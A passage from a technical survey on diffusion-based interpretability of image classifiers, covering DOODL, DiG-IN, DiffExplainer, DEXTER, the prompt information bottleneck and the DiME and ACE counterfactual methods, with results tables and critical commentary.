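Given x′ and y′, one can compute ε_θ(x′) and solve the second line for y, then compute ε_θ(y) and solve the first line for x. The backward pass can therefore rebuild each earlier latent from the later one. Another reversible step mixes the two copies to keep them close together. However, each denoising step needs two noise predictions instead of one.

After each update, DOODL averages the copies and rescales the result to the length of the original random draw. Random noise with 16,384 entries almost always has a length close to 128, so rescaling keeps the input's length typical of the noise the diffusion model normally starts from. This is a weak safeguard because an array in which every entry equals 1 also has length 128.

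In the most relevant test, Wallace and colleagues guided image generation with ordinary classifiers trained to distinguish bird species, dog breeds or aircraft types, many of which Stable Diffusion cannot draw from their names. They measured how much the guidance changed the FID between generated and real images of a class.

| Guidance | Birds | Dogs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOODL | −3.2% | −5.3% | −0.4% |
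| Gradient at the denoised estimate | +6.1% | +0.27% | +13.7% |

The one-step method made the images worse in all three cases, while DOODL improved them slightly. Each FID value is noisy because there were only four random seeds per class. Wallace and colleagues suggest that aircraft improved least because the types differ in subtle structure and have few textures to guide the search.

People also judged whether a generated dog was the same dog as in a reference photograph, in the setting that the prompt described. A majority said yes for 14% of DOODL's images and 1% of those from one-step guidance. On general visual appeal, people preferred DOODL in 48% of comparisons and the one-step method in 45%. DOODL was more likely to warp the content. The exact gradient seems to help most when the target is specific. None of these tests measures whether the picture explains the classifier.

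### A search without a guidance strength

Optimizing the inputs removes the one-step approximation, but the method no longer samples from the tilted distribution. The objective has no β and no term that favors probable images.

In the earlier example with the one-number prior N(0, 1), deterministic sampling with many small steps returns the starting noise unchanged. A unit with activation a(x) = −(x − 3)² responds most strongly at 3. Tilting the prior with β = 0.5 gives a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and variance 0.5, a compromise between the unit and the prior. Gradient ascent on the starting noise with step size 0.1 instead covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3 at each update. After 20 updates, every starting value is almost exactly 3, which the prior exceeds in only 0.13% of draws. Stopping after three updates gives a mean of about 1.46, close to that of the tilted distribution,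 but a variance of only 0.26.

The number of updates therefore plays a role similar to β's, but we can't say in general which distribution the pictures come from. DiG-IN's pictures stay realistic partly because the search starts from an ordinary generated image and takes few small steps. Zhou and colleagues' objection that an optimized image may be atypical also applies. Starting from different noise gives some variety.

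### Pictures of individual neurons

For neurons, the search needs a good starting prompt, because with so few updates it can't travel far. Augustin and colleagues automated the choice:

1. Find the five training photographs that activate the neuron most.
2. Ask CogAgent, a model that answers questions about images, to list the most important objects in them.
3. Generate eight images for each object from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by its name.
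4. Start the search from the prompt whose images have the highest mean activation.

They applied this to the last layer before the class scores in an SE-ResNet-D 152, a convolutional classifier that learns to reweight its channels. Four neurons in that layer respond to different kinds of water. In the images made for each one, the target neuron's activation averaged between 12.7 and 18.2, while the other neurons in this comparison averaged at most 2.7. The next table shows activations for two of the water neurons and a third neuron, with two example images per cell.

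| Neuron | Starting word | Training photographs | Prompt alone | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 494 | water | 7.95, 7.24 | 0.02, 2.12 | 17.61, 16.42 |
| 798 | water | 5.84, 5.31 | 0.81, 0.35 | 10.66, 12.83 |
| 90 | hill | 7.57, 5.89 | 0.23, 2.51 | 7.90, 15.13 |

Prompting alone barely activated neurons 494 and 798, so "water" is too broad a description of them. Both searches began with that word but ended with different kinds of water, and each neuron responded differently to the two results. The prompt and Stable Diffusion alone should not produce such a difference, so this is good evidence that the classifier contributed something specific.

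The activations are harder to interpret. For each of the 16 example neurons that Augustin and colleagues show, the generated pictures had a mean activation 3% to 109% higher than the strongest training photograph. But on ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues found that MACO and Fourier pictures of inner neurons usually activated them less than the strongest real images did. The comparison is loose because the networks and the choice of neurons differ.

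A high activation could also come partly from a faint adversarial pattern in a realistic picture. Low activations of the other water neurons don't rule this out, because an adversarial pattern can also activate one neuron without activating the others. One could check by measuring whether the neuron responds more to real photographs of the kind of water in the picture than to photographs of other water.

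The procedure shows one concept per neuron, and Augustin and colleagues do not claim that it is complete. It builds the starting prompt from only five photographs and keeps only the best-scoring object. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things, like the ResNet50 channel for burritos and dogs' bodies, would probably appear to respond to only one of them. Something missing from the training set could appear only if the search reached it from another starting point.

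### Raising and lowering a neuron in a photograph

Starting from a real photograph avoids some of this dependence on a generated scene. Augustin and colleagues call the results *neuron counterfactuals*, such as the fiddler crab images in which sand appears or disappears around the crab. The method first finds inputs that reproduce the photograph. A vision-language model writes a caption, and running DDIM backwards gives an approximate starting noise. *Null-text inversion* then adjusts the null text at each step until the sampler closely recreates the photograph.

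To raise a neuron's activation φ_n, the search solves

```
max  φ_n(x) − 25 · ‖M_z ⊙ (z₀ − z_photo)‖² − 250 · ‖M_x ⊙ (x − x_photo)‖²
```

M_z and M_x are masks that equal 1 on the main object and 0 elsewhere, in the latent and in the image. The penalty therefore discourages changes to the object and leaves the background free to change. To lower the neuron's activation instead, the method reverses the sign of φ_n. To build the masks, it picks five points from the area highlighted by the cross-attention maps for the words of the class name and passes them to a segmentation model.

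The table gives the activation in ResNet50 for two photographs of each class, followed by the classifier's confidence in the class. The prairie-chicken neuron responds to dry grass.

| Photograph | Neuron raised | Original | Neuron lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler crab 1 | 5.74, 0.99 | 2.24, 0.93 | 0.02, 0.04 |
| Fiddler crab 2 | 3.10, 0.95 | 1.31, 0.86 | 0.17, 0.16 |
| Prairie chicken 1 | 5.88, 0.97 | 3.23, 0.87 | 0.08, 0.01 |
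| Prairie chicken 2 | 6.78, 0.80 | 3.28, 0.57 | 0.32, 0.00 |

For comparison, Singla and Feizi's pixel-space attack reached about 10 on the crab neuron, with a confidence of 0.00 in "fiddler crab", and about 14 on the prairie-chicken neuron.

Removing the background feature reduced the classifier's confidence to almost zero, even though the animal was still in the picture. Other neurons had less consistent effects. For a neuron associated with the class "bee", raising the activation lowered the confidence in "bee" for five of six photographs, perhaps partly because the new background excited neurons for other classes. For a neuron associated with "gondola", lowering the activation left the confidence at 0.87 or higher for five of six photographs. A neuron can therefore contribute to a class on average without controlling the decision on a given photograph.

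The crab and grass pictures still contain the animal, so they show only that the classifier needs the background there, though Augustin and colleagues take them as a strong suggestion that the background alone can trigger the class. A second experiment supports that claim for other features. The researchers started from photographs of other classes and maximized combinations of last-layer neurons that earlier work had labelled spurious. Maximizing one combination changed the surface of the water in a photograph of an alligator and raised the confidence in "great white shark" from 0.09 to 0.41, without drawing any part of a shark. Maximizing another raised the confidence in "fireboat" for a photograph of a grey whale from 0.00 to 0.97.

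The same method can maximize the probability of a class while preserving the background instead of the object. This turns a photograph into a visual counterfactual (the group calls it a UVCE) for another class.

### Images on which two classifiers disagree

Because the loss can involve several networks, DiG-IN can also search for pictures that separate two classifiers f and g:

```
max  p_f(y | x) − p_g(y | x)
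```

The search starts from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the name of class y. Maximizing one classifier's confidence alone tends to give a standard example of the class. The second term pushes the image towards cases that only one of the networks classifies as y.

Augustin and colleagues first compared an adversarially robust ViT-S (a small vision transformer) with an ordinary one, using two pictures each of a cabbage, a koala, a brown bear and a dugong. The ordinary network recognized seven of the eight starting pictures with a confidence of at least 0.92. After the optimization, its confidence was at most 0.06 on all eight, while the robust network's was between 0.66 and 0.92. The objects kept their shape but lost their texture, and looked like smooth cartoons. Reversing the objective gave richer texture and changed the shapes. Both results fit the known tendency of robust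 networks to rely on shape.

The second comparison was between a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet and CLIP, used as a *zero-shot* classifier. CLIP is not trained on the ImageNet classes and picks the class whose name has the text encoding most similar to the encoding of the image. The search found waffles that CLIP classified as "waffle iron", stone bridges that it classified as "steel arch bridge", and a spoon on a wooden table that it classified as "wooden spoon". It also found a picture with the words "space bar" in front of outer space, which CLIP classified as the key on a keyboard. The mistakes seem to come from the way CLIP combines the words of a class name. Replacing the ConvNeXt with a ViT led to mostly the same errors.

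Mistakes found on diffusion-generated images might not occur on real photographs, so Augustin and colleagues searched for matching images in LAION-5B, a collection of several billion captioned images from the web, using phrases such as "an image of an arch bridge". On the two stone bridges they show, CLIP's confidence in "steel arch bridge" was 0.98 and 0.99, while the ConvNeXt's was 0.00 on both. On two waffles, CLIP's confidence in "waffle iron" was 1.00 on both, while the ConvNeXt's was 0.18 and 0.02.

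The retrieval worked less well in other cases. Some kinds of waffle also gave the ConvNeXt a high confidence in "waffle iron", and few real images matched the "space bar" picture. Retrieved examples also don't show how common a mistake is, but for the bridges we know that CLIP assigns 14% of ImageNet's validation photographs of viaducts to "steel arch bridge". Of all DiG-IN's findings, this one depends least on the diffusion model, which was used only to find what to check.

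When two networks disagree, both can be wrong. For "goblet", the search found empty wine glasses that a ConvNeXt classified as "goblet" and a ViT as "red wine". According to Augustin and colleagues, both labels were wrong because no ImageNet class fits an empty wine glass.

### The starting prompt and what Stable Diffusion can draw

The classifier is responsible only for the change between the starting picture and the final one, because Stable Diffusion draws whatever the prompt names. Augustin and colleagues therefore show the starting pictures next to the optimized ones when they compare classifiers. As a further control, running the same search with a random combination of neurons in place of the neuron would show how much the picture changes when the target has no particular meaning.

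The starting point also limits what the search can find. In the comparison of the ViT and the ConvNeXt, one starting image for "goblet" had confidences of 0.86 and 0.68, and searching for an image that only the ViT would classify as a goblet changed neither. Because the problem has many local maxima and the search makes only 15 updates, such a failure is only weak evidence that no such image exists.

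Optimization can also fail when Stable Diffusion doesn't associate a class name with the right kind of object. "Clumber" is a breed of spaniel in ImageNet, but Stable Diffusion doesn't link the word to dogs, and an attempt to turn another spaniel into a Clumber began with a picture of a person. The optimization restored the background but not the dog, and the classifier's confidence in "Clumber" reached only 0.03. DOODL's results on birds and dogs suggest that using a classifier to optimize only the starting noise can partly make up for such gaps, although FID improved only slightly.

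CLIP errors may be unusually easy for this method to find. Stable Diffusion encodes its prompts with a CLIP text encoder, and the CLIP classifier in the experiment was trained on a related collection of web images. If both networks confuse a bar in space with a space bar, the search may start close to the mistake. A classifier whose errors have nothing to do with language would be a harder test, especially if its training images were unlike Stable Diffusion's.

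## Can an optimized text prompt explain a unit or a class?

DiG-IN uses a text prompt only as a starting point, and no sentence describes the finished picture. Prompt optimization instead produces a prompt as its result. It leaves the diffusion model unchanged, draws the starting noise at random, and searches for a prompt whose pictures excite the unit on average. The prompt can be *soft*, made of vectors that need not correspond to words, or *hard*, made of real words. Hard prompts are readable but can express much less than soft ones.

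### Soft prompts

A text encoder normally begins by looking up a vector for each word fragment. The soft-prompt method of Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *DiffExplainer*, replaces some of these vectors with free ones and optimizes them. The shortest version has a single free vector, which in Stable Diffusion 1.4 means 768 numbers. Write x(z, t) for the image that the diffusion model makes from starting noise z and prompt t. The objectives are

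```
neuron:  t* = argmax over t of  E_z [ a( x(z, t) ) ]
class:   t* = argmin over t of  E_z [ −log p( y | x(z, t) ) ]
```

Neither objective penalizes unrealistic images, because the diffusion model is supposed to keep them realistic. The gradient passes through the classifier and the whole denoising run, so DiffExplainer uses a latent consistency model, a fast version of a diffusion model that needs fewer than ten steps.

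DiffExplainer draws new noise z at every update, so it optimizes the prompt vectors for an average over z. If the noise stayed the same, the vectors would adapt to it and the prompt would stop working for any other noise. Because the prompt generates many images, an adversarial pattern would have to appear in most of them to help the optimization much. This is probably harder than fitting a pattern to a single image.

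The user can also keep part of the prompt fixed. Putting "A texture of" or "A shape of" before the free vectors tends to produce pictures of textures or shapes that raise the class score.

### When the object is missing from the picture

Pennisi and colleagues tested an early ImageNet classifier called CaffeNet, the adversarially robust ResNet-50 from *Salient ImageNet*, and a ResNet-50 trained on faces. For CaffeNet's class "dog sled", the pictures generated from the optimized prompts showed dogs, snow and trees but no sled. For "bee" they showed flowers, and for "flagpole" the American flag. For the robust network's class "padlock", they showed a wooden surface without a padlock.

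In 2016, Anh Nguyen and colleagues published a method that searches the inputs of a generator network. For the class "bee", it kept producing images of bees. Pennisi and colleagues argue that the method hides the classifier's biases because it can produce only what its generator learned from the training images, while text embeddings cover a wider range of images.

The wider range doesn't fully explain the difference, because a generator trained on ImageNet has seen plenty of flowers and could presumably have drawn them too. The bee may also be missing because the search stopped too early. Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge that their optimization depends on the random seed and sometimes gets stuck in a local optimum. If CaffeNet labels a picture of flowers "bee", flowers are enough to produce the label, but the classifier may still respond more strongly to an actual bee. Comparing its confidence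 on the generated flowers with its confidence on photographs of bees away from flowers would help settle whether it does.

Pennisi and colleagues also used the method to sort neurons into core and spurious ones automatically, on 90 classes from *Salient ImageNet*. For each of a class's top five neurons, they optimized a prompt, generated ten pictures, and used a segmentation model to mark the pixels of the class object. They labeled a neuron core if the object filled enough of the picture. For animals, agreement with the human labels exceeded 80% when all five neurons of a class had the same label. For classes with both core and spurious neurons, it fell to about 50%.

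They attribute the low figure to errors in the human labels. The objective is another possible cause, because it rewards the class probability as well as the neuron:

```
t* = argmin over t of  E_z [ −log p( y | x(z, t) ) − a( x(z, t) ) ]
```

The class term is the same for all five neurons, so it may make their pictures alike. The method could then work for classes whose neurons are all core or all spurious without being able to distinguish individual neurons. Zhou and colleagues show how an extra objective can affect the pictures. They guided images towards both a DINOv3 feature and a text description scored by CLIP. As the CLIP score rose from 4 to 41, the content of the pictures changed a great deal, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7.

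In a user study, 100 graduate students in computer science rated from 1 to 5 how closely a picture resembled the highlighted part of a photograph. DiffExplainer averaged 3.08, which is clearly higher than the 2.40 for Singla and Feizi's pixel-space attack but only the middle of the scale. In another test, each of six age groups in the face classifier's training data contained people of only one ethnicity. The pictures for each age group showed that ethnicity, which shows that the method can reveal a very strong bias.

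### How DEXTER searches for words

Real words can't change by small amounts, so gradient ascent doesn't apply to them directly. An early variant of DiffExplainer got around this and returned "a picture of flower cluster" for the robust network's "bee" class. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, developed the idea into a full method. They use BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to propose the words:

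1. Write a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___ and ___ and ___ and ___", and put one learnable vector of 768 numbers in front of it.
2. Have BERT score all 30,522 entries in its vocabulary for each blank.
3. Choose one entry per blank with the Gumbel-softmax.
4. Translate each entry into the vocabulary of CLIP's text encoder, which Stable Diffusion uses.
5. Generate one image in four denoising steps and pass it to the classifier.
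6. Compute the loss and update the learnable vector. Everything else stays fixed.

The *Gumbel-softmax* makes the third step differentiable. It adds random noise g, drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to BERT's scores l and picks the word with the highest total. This selects each word with its probability under softmax(l). If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the method picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. For the backward pass, it replaces the hard choice with the smooth function softmax(l + g), which has a usable gradient. The randomness also lets the search occasionally try unlikely words.

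A matrix translates BERT's vocabulary into CLIP's, with a row for each BERT entry and a column for each of CLIP's 49,408 entries. Each row has a single 1 in the column of the same word, or only zeros if CLIP has no match. A word without a match gives the diffusion model a vector of zeros, so the search comes to avoid that word.

The activation loss is −a(x) for a neuron and −log p(y|x) for a class. On its own it barely worked, because the gradient that reached the learnable vector after passing through the classifier, the diffusion model and BERT was too small. DEXTER therefore adds a second loss with a shorter path. For each blank i, it remembers the *pseudo-label* yᵢ, the word that has led to the lowest activation loss so far, and trains BERT's output towards it:

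```
loss = activation loss − Σᵢ log sᵢ(yᵢ)
```

Here sᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability BERT gives to word yᵢ in blank i. A word can replace the current pseudo-label only if its loss, averaged over all the steps in which BERT chose it, is lower. The averaging is meant to keep out words that did well by chance, but as printed, the rule still lets in a word whose first image happens to score well, because its average is then a single value.

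The pseudo-label loss works without the classifier's gradient. BERT generates candidate words, the classifier scores the resulting pictures, and the loss makes the best word more likely. This is closer to trial and error than to gradient ascent, and it should be much less exposed to adversarial gradients.

### Scores and ablation

Carnemolla and colleagues tested the prompts on 30 classes of the robust ResNet-50. *Salient ImageNet* labels all five top neurons as spurious in 15 of these classes and as core in the other 15. For each prompt, they generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion and counted how many the classifier assigned to the intended class. The table gives the average counts.

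| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER, six words | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |
| Six words, no pseudo-label loss | 15.5 | 8.1 | 11.8 |
| DEXTER, one word | 34.0 | 53.9 | 43.9 |
| One word, no pseudo-label loss | 11.1 | 36.3 | 23.7 |

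DEXTER did about as well as the class name on the core classes and scored 20 points higher on the spurious classes. Scores vary so much between classes that this gap is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of scores are treated as independent, though a class-by-class comparison might be more precise. The DiffExplainer row probably understates that method's performance, because the comparison replaces its soft prompt with a text caption.

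DEXTER's six-word search almost always failed without the pseudo-label loss. The ablation did not test that loss alone, so it does not show whether the classifier's gradient contributes anything.

The one-word results also show that the search can miss an easy answer. Ten of the 15 core classes have common one-word names, such as "lion", "cello" and "jeep", and these ten average 95.6 when the prompt is just the class name. Finding only these names would have given an average of about 64 over the 15 classes, even if the other five had scored zero, but the one-word search averaged 54. If an optimized prompt doesn't mention an object, that is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores it.

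When the search does find the class name, we learn little about the classifier. In one run for "patio", the pseudo-label moved from "head" and "book" through "house", "courtyard" and "terrace" to "patio". Stable Diffusion then draws a patio because the prompt names one, which is the simplest form of prior dominance. The spurious classes are more informative, but for six of them, including "puck", "howler monkey" and "space bar", the pictures Stable Diffusion drew from the class name alone scored 8 or lower. DEXTER may do better on these classes partly because it finds words for things that Stable Diffusion can draw.

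### What people saw in the pictures

Carnemolla and colleagues also used DEXTER on inner neurons of the same network, with one word per neuron. They showed 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk participants 15 generated pictures each, from either DEXTER or DiffExplainer, beside a photograph with a heatmap of the neuron's activation. The participants chose what the picture and the highlighted area had in common: shape, colour, texture, material, meaning, context, several of these, or nothing.

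DiffExplainer did better on perceptual features (shape, colour and texture), while DEXTER did better on conceptual ones (meaning and context) and got fewer answers of "nothing". The distributions of answers differed significantly, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.032). The split makes sense because DiffExplainer's free vectors can push an image towards a texture that has no name, and often produce abstract patterns, whereas each word in a DEXTER prompt brings in a whole recognizable object or scene.

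The study measures resemblance to a heatmap, which can cover several things at once. Unlike the covered-photograph tests of MACO and VITAL, it doesn't test whether either kind of picture helps people predict what will activate the neuron.

### Finding biases that were already known

A stronger test uses classifiers with a known bias. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. DEXTER ran four times for each class, filling one blank in the prompt each time and excluding the words it had already found. For landbirds it returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and for waterbirds "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". None of these words names a bird. The prompt didn't mention the classes, so the backgrounds must have come from the classifier's scores.

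CelebA is a dataset of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. For the class "blond", DEXTER returned "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". "Woman" and "girl" point to this bias, but "person" and "head" would fit almost any face.

Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to repair the classifiers. They used CLIP to measure how similar each training photograph was to the words for each class. If a landbird photograph was closer to the waterbird words than to the landbird words, they put it in the group of unusual cases. They then retrained the classifiers with distributionally robust optimization, which focuses on the group with the worst results. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

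| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7 | 62.6 |
| Robust optimization, true groups | 90.0 | 89.9 |
| Robust optimization, Bias-to-Text groups | 90.4 | 90.7 |
| LADDER | 89.2 | 92.4 |
| Robust optimization, DEXTER groups | 91.3 | 90.5 |

DEXTER's words were as useful as the true group labels, but two methods that get their words from real photographs did about equally well. Bias-to-Text takes keywords from captions of misclassified photographs, and LADDER has a language model suggest biases based on predictions with low confidence. DEXTER's advantage is that its word search needs no photographs, which helps when the training data are private, although the repair still uses the training set. Both biases are easy to name, so these results may not carry over to a bias that has no simple name.

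### Reports written by a language model

To explain a class in writing, DEXTER generates 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class. GPT-4o mini describes each one in a sentence, and a second instance reads the descriptions and writes a report, which must conclude whether the class is biased. Finding the prompt takes about ten minutes per class.

To test the reports, Carnemolla and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on the FairFaces dataset to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One network's training data had equal numbers of men and women in both age groups. The other's had more men than women in the younger group and more women than men in the older one. The 100 participants rated how well each report identified whether there was gender bias, and the average rating was 4.0 out of 5. The reports had an average similarity of 0.90 to reports that the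 same language model wrote from the training photographs.

These ratings are less convincing than they look. The participants knew which classifier had the bias, so they could check a report only against that fact. The report on the biased younger class lists skin tone and idealized facial features first, and only then mentions a "slight focus" on men. The report on the biased older class says the people look too young and mostly have light skin. Skin tone wasn't part of the bias the researchers introduced, and it may come from the faces Stable Diffusion tends to draw. The language model is also told to look for bias, which could make it more likely to report some.

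Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether the reports on the 30 ImageNet classes contained invented content. They extracted the main visual cues from each report and added them to a prompt with the class name. The average score rose from 64.7 to 81.1. Scores rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. Adding a grid of framed artworks in black and white to the "space bar" prompt raised its score from 6 to 57. For "rifle", adding people in dark clothing lowered the score from 85 to 68.

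The reports probably contain something specific to the classifier, such as the grid, which few people would think of when describing a space bar. The cues don't seem to work just because more detail helps Stable Diffusion draw the class, since ChatGPT's descriptions also added detail and scored slightly below the class name alone.

Another test replaced the first pseudo-label with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The average score was 76.8, compared with 75.4 normally. This shows that the search can recover from a bad start. Both conditions used BERT and Stable Diffusion, so the test doesn't rule out biases in those models.

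Comparisons between classifiers have the same problem. DEXTER's report called the class "jeep" biased in an ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the robust one. It called "baseball player" biased in all four networks tested, which Carnemolla and colleagues take as a sign of bias in the dataset. But all four were also tested with the same diffusion model and report writer, so a bias in either would produce the same result.

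### The prompt information bottleneck

Zhou and colleagues argue that any search over prompts has a built-in limit, which they call the *prompt information bottleneck*. Each prompt makes the diffusion model produce one distribution of images, so the search can only choose among these distributions, and the tilted distribution may not be one of them.

Their theorem follows from the identity used earlier to show that tilting reaches a given average activation with the smallest KL divergence from the prior. For any distribution q, the identity gives q's divergence from the prior as KL(q ‖ q_β) + β · E_q[a] − log Z(β).

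Suppose the tilted distribution q_β has an average activation of m, and a prompt produces a distribution q with an average of at least m. The last two terms are then at least β · m − log Z(β), which is the divergence of q_β itself from the prior. This gives

```
KL(q ‖ p) ≥ KL(q_β ‖ p) + KL(q ‖ q_β)
```

The prompt's pictures are therefore further from natural images than they need to be, by at least their divergence from the tilted distribution.

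In the earlier one-number example, tilting N(0, 1) to a target average of 2 gave N(2, 1), whose divergence from N(0, 1) is 2 nats. Suppose that each prompt produces a normal distribution with a variance of 0.25, because a prompt narrows down what the picture shows. The prompt with a mean of 2 reaches the target, but its divergence from N(0, 1) is about 2.32 nats. The extra 0.32 nats is its divergence from N(2, 1), which arises because its pictures are less varied than they should be. If no prompt had a mean above 1, the search couldn't reach the target.

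The theorem assumes that the tilted distribution exists, that it has an average activation of exactly m, and that β is not negative. Because it assumes nothing about text and holds for any restricted set of distributions, it doesn't show how much worse prompts do than the tilted distribution. The difference is zero if some prompt produces that distribution. The inequality also applies to the pictures from Zhou and colleagues' sampler, EnergyDPS, which only approximates the tilted distribution.

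Their claim that prompts may work for class logits but fail for inner features is therefore empirical. It is plausible because classes have names, while an inner feature may respond to a particular curve or to two unrelated things.

### Evidence on inner features

DEXTER's activation scores are all for classes, so they can't be used to test this claim. Zhou and colleagues ran both methods on DINOv3, where the units were features learned in the style of a sparse autoencoder, which looks for directions in a network's activations such that only a few are active at once. On a feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, DEXTER reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues report that the search was often unstable on such features, but they give the activation for only this one. DEXTER's one-word search also missed obvious class names, so the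 low activation could be due to the search, the limits of language, or both.

DiffExplainer with five free vectors did not have this problem. Across 100 features, it reached nearly the same activation as the other methods, although raters found its pictures harder to read than those from EnergyDPS. So the strong claim that prompts can't activate inner features is false for soft prompts. The result fits the theorem, which allows a prompt to reach the target if the pictures become less natural, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure that loss of naturalness on DINOv3.

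Some of the difference in readability may come from the diffusion models and not from the prompts. EnergyDPS used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the images for learning the features, while DiffExplainer normally uses a fast text-to-image model. Running EnergyDPS on DiffExplainer's diffusion model would separate the two effects.

DiG-IN reports two water neurons that the word "water" alone barely activated, which is independent evidence that a short hard prompt can be too coarse. A longer description might have distinguished the two kinds of water these neurons respond to. Searching over full sentences instead of six separate words would be a fairer test of what language can express.

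## How do diffusion models show what would change a decision?

Optimized prompts and neuron visualizations describe a classifier in general. Understanding a single decision requires knowing what would have to change in the photograph for the classifier to choose another class. A visual counterfactual is an edited copy of the photograph that the classifier assigns to that other class. People often explain their own judgements this way, for instance by saying they would have called an animal a zebra if it had stripes.

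### Valid, realistic and close

Augustin and colleagues, in their work on diffusion counterfactuals (DVCE), make three demands of the edited image:

1. *Validity*: the classifier assigns it to the target class with high probability.
2. *Realism*: it looks as much as possible like a natural photograph.
3. *Closeness*: it differs from the original only by the smallest meaningful change that alters the class, for example by changing the animal and leaving the background alone.

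An adversarial example is valid, and it is closer to the original in pixel distance than any useful counterfactual. But the change is noise, so a person who compares the two images learns nothing about the classes. The third demand rules it out by requiring a meaningful change, and no simple pixel distance can measure whether a change is meaningful.

Realism also matters for interpretation. If an edit adds both an object and strange artefacts, it is unclear whether the classifier reacted to the object or to the image no longer resembling its training data. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) make this point in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, and they also ask for diverse edits. If several edits of one photograph all change the same feature, that feature probably matters a lot for the decision.

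As in other guided diffusion, the difficulty is getting a usable gradient from a classifier trained only on clean images. The methods differ in how they solve this and in how hard their test is. Many papers edit faces from CelebA, where the classifier makes a two-way decision such as smiling or not smiling. The diffusion model is trained only on faces, so every sample is already a face, and adding a smile changes only one small region. On ImageNet, the edit has to turn one of 1,000 kinds of object into another. Results on faces are therefore weak evidence of how well a method works on ImageNet, since an ordinary DenseNet121 gives good enough gradients to change a smile, but an ordinary ImageNet classifier produced almost no visible change when it alone guided a diffusion model.

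### DiME: a finished image at every step

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME, to their knowledge the first use of diffusion models for counterfactuals. It never shows the classifier a blurry estimate:

1. Add noise to the photograph up to step 60 of 200, so that its coarse structure survives.
2. Copy the noisy image and denoise the copy completely, without guidance.
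3. Evaluate the classifier's loss for the target class on this clean copy, plus a penalty for looking different from the original.
4. Use the gradient to shift the next denoising step of the noisy image, and return to step 2.

The first clean copy takes about 60 denoising steps, the next 59, and so on. The total is 60 · 61 / 2 = 1,830 evaluations of the diffusion model, close to the roughly 1,800 that Jeanneret and colleagues report for one explanation. If the classifier still gives the old answer at the end, DiME starts again with a larger weight on the classifier's loss. It stops if the answer hasn't changed after weights of 8, 10 and 15.

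Backpropagating through up to 60 denoising steps would take too much memory, so DiME takes a shortcut. It solves the formula for the forward process for the clean image x and treats the noise ε as fixed:

```
x = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε) / √ᾱₜ     so     ∂x/∂xₜ ≈ 1/√ᾱₜ
```

The gradient for the noisy image is then the gradient for the clean image times a number. This skips the filtering that a backward pass through the denoiser would provide, so adversarial directions enter the update at full strength, and only the later denoising steps can remove them. On faces, those steps seem to be enough. The next table shows the share of decisions that each variant flipped on a small validation set.

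| Variant | Flipped decisions |
|---|---|
| Noise and denoise, no guidance | 8.6% |
| Classifier reads the noisy image | 19.7% |
| Gradient at the original photograph, reused at every step | 70.0% |
| DiME | 97.9% |

The clean image clearly matters. The first row shows that noising and denoising a face changes some decisions without any influence from the classifier, so a flipped decision is weak evidence that the classifier shaped the edit.

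On the smile task, DiME's FID was 3.17, against 29.4 for an earlier method called DiVE. Jeanneret and colleagues found that DiVE flipped only 44.6% of decisions in its original setting. With more optimization it flipped 92.0%, but its FID rose to 36.8. DiME's edits of the same face also varied more from run to run than DiVE's, although random noise is DiME's only source of variety.

They were less impressed by their own score for closeness. The usual measure counts how many labelled face attributes change along with the target, and fewer is better. In CelebA, however, many attributes go together with smiling. If a classifier has learned such a correlation, a counterfactual that reveals it has to change the correlated attribute as well, and the measure punishes it for that. Their alternative, *correlation difference*, compares two correlations for every attribute a:

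```
CD = Σₐ | c(q, a) − c_M(q, a) |
```

Here c(q, a) is the correlation between the attribute under study q and attribute a in the dataset's labels, and c_M(q, a) is the correlation between the changes the method makes to q and a. Smaller values are better. DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE 2.36, so DiME's lead on the older measure (3.72 changed attributes against 4.63) almost disappeared. A weakness of the new measure is that it treats the correlations in the labels as correct, but a classifier may not have learned all of them.

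### ACE: an adversarial attack through a filter

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie took the opposite route a year later. DiME steers the generation of an image with a classifier. Their second method, ACE (adversarial counterfactual explanations), runs an ordinary adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model to clean up the result. Let F(x′) be the image that comes out when one adds a little noise to x′ and denoises it again. ACE searches for

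```
x* = argmin over x′ of   loss( F(x′), target class ) + λ · distance(x′, x)
```

The attack is PGD with 50 steps and no limit on the size of the change. The gradient passes through the classifier and through every denoising step in F. Because F removes fine noise, only changes that survive denoising can affect the classifier's output. The classifier's weights do not change, and *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors (2025)*, a paper on networks that predict a number instead of a class, lists this among ACE's strengths.

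Backpropagating through F is practical because F has few steps. On CelebA, F uses 5 of 50 steps, so the whole attack takes about 250 evaluations of the diffusion model and as many backward passes. Using few steps also leaves the face mostly intact, but it means F can only filter out fine patterns. An adversarial pattern that remains after five denoising steps would still lower the loss.

Even this light denoising changes things that have nothing to do with the target. Someone's hairstyle may change while the attack works on the smile. ACE therefore has a second stage:

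1. Compare the result of the attack with the photograph, pixel by pixel.
2. Enlarge the regions of strong change slightly and keep them as a mask.
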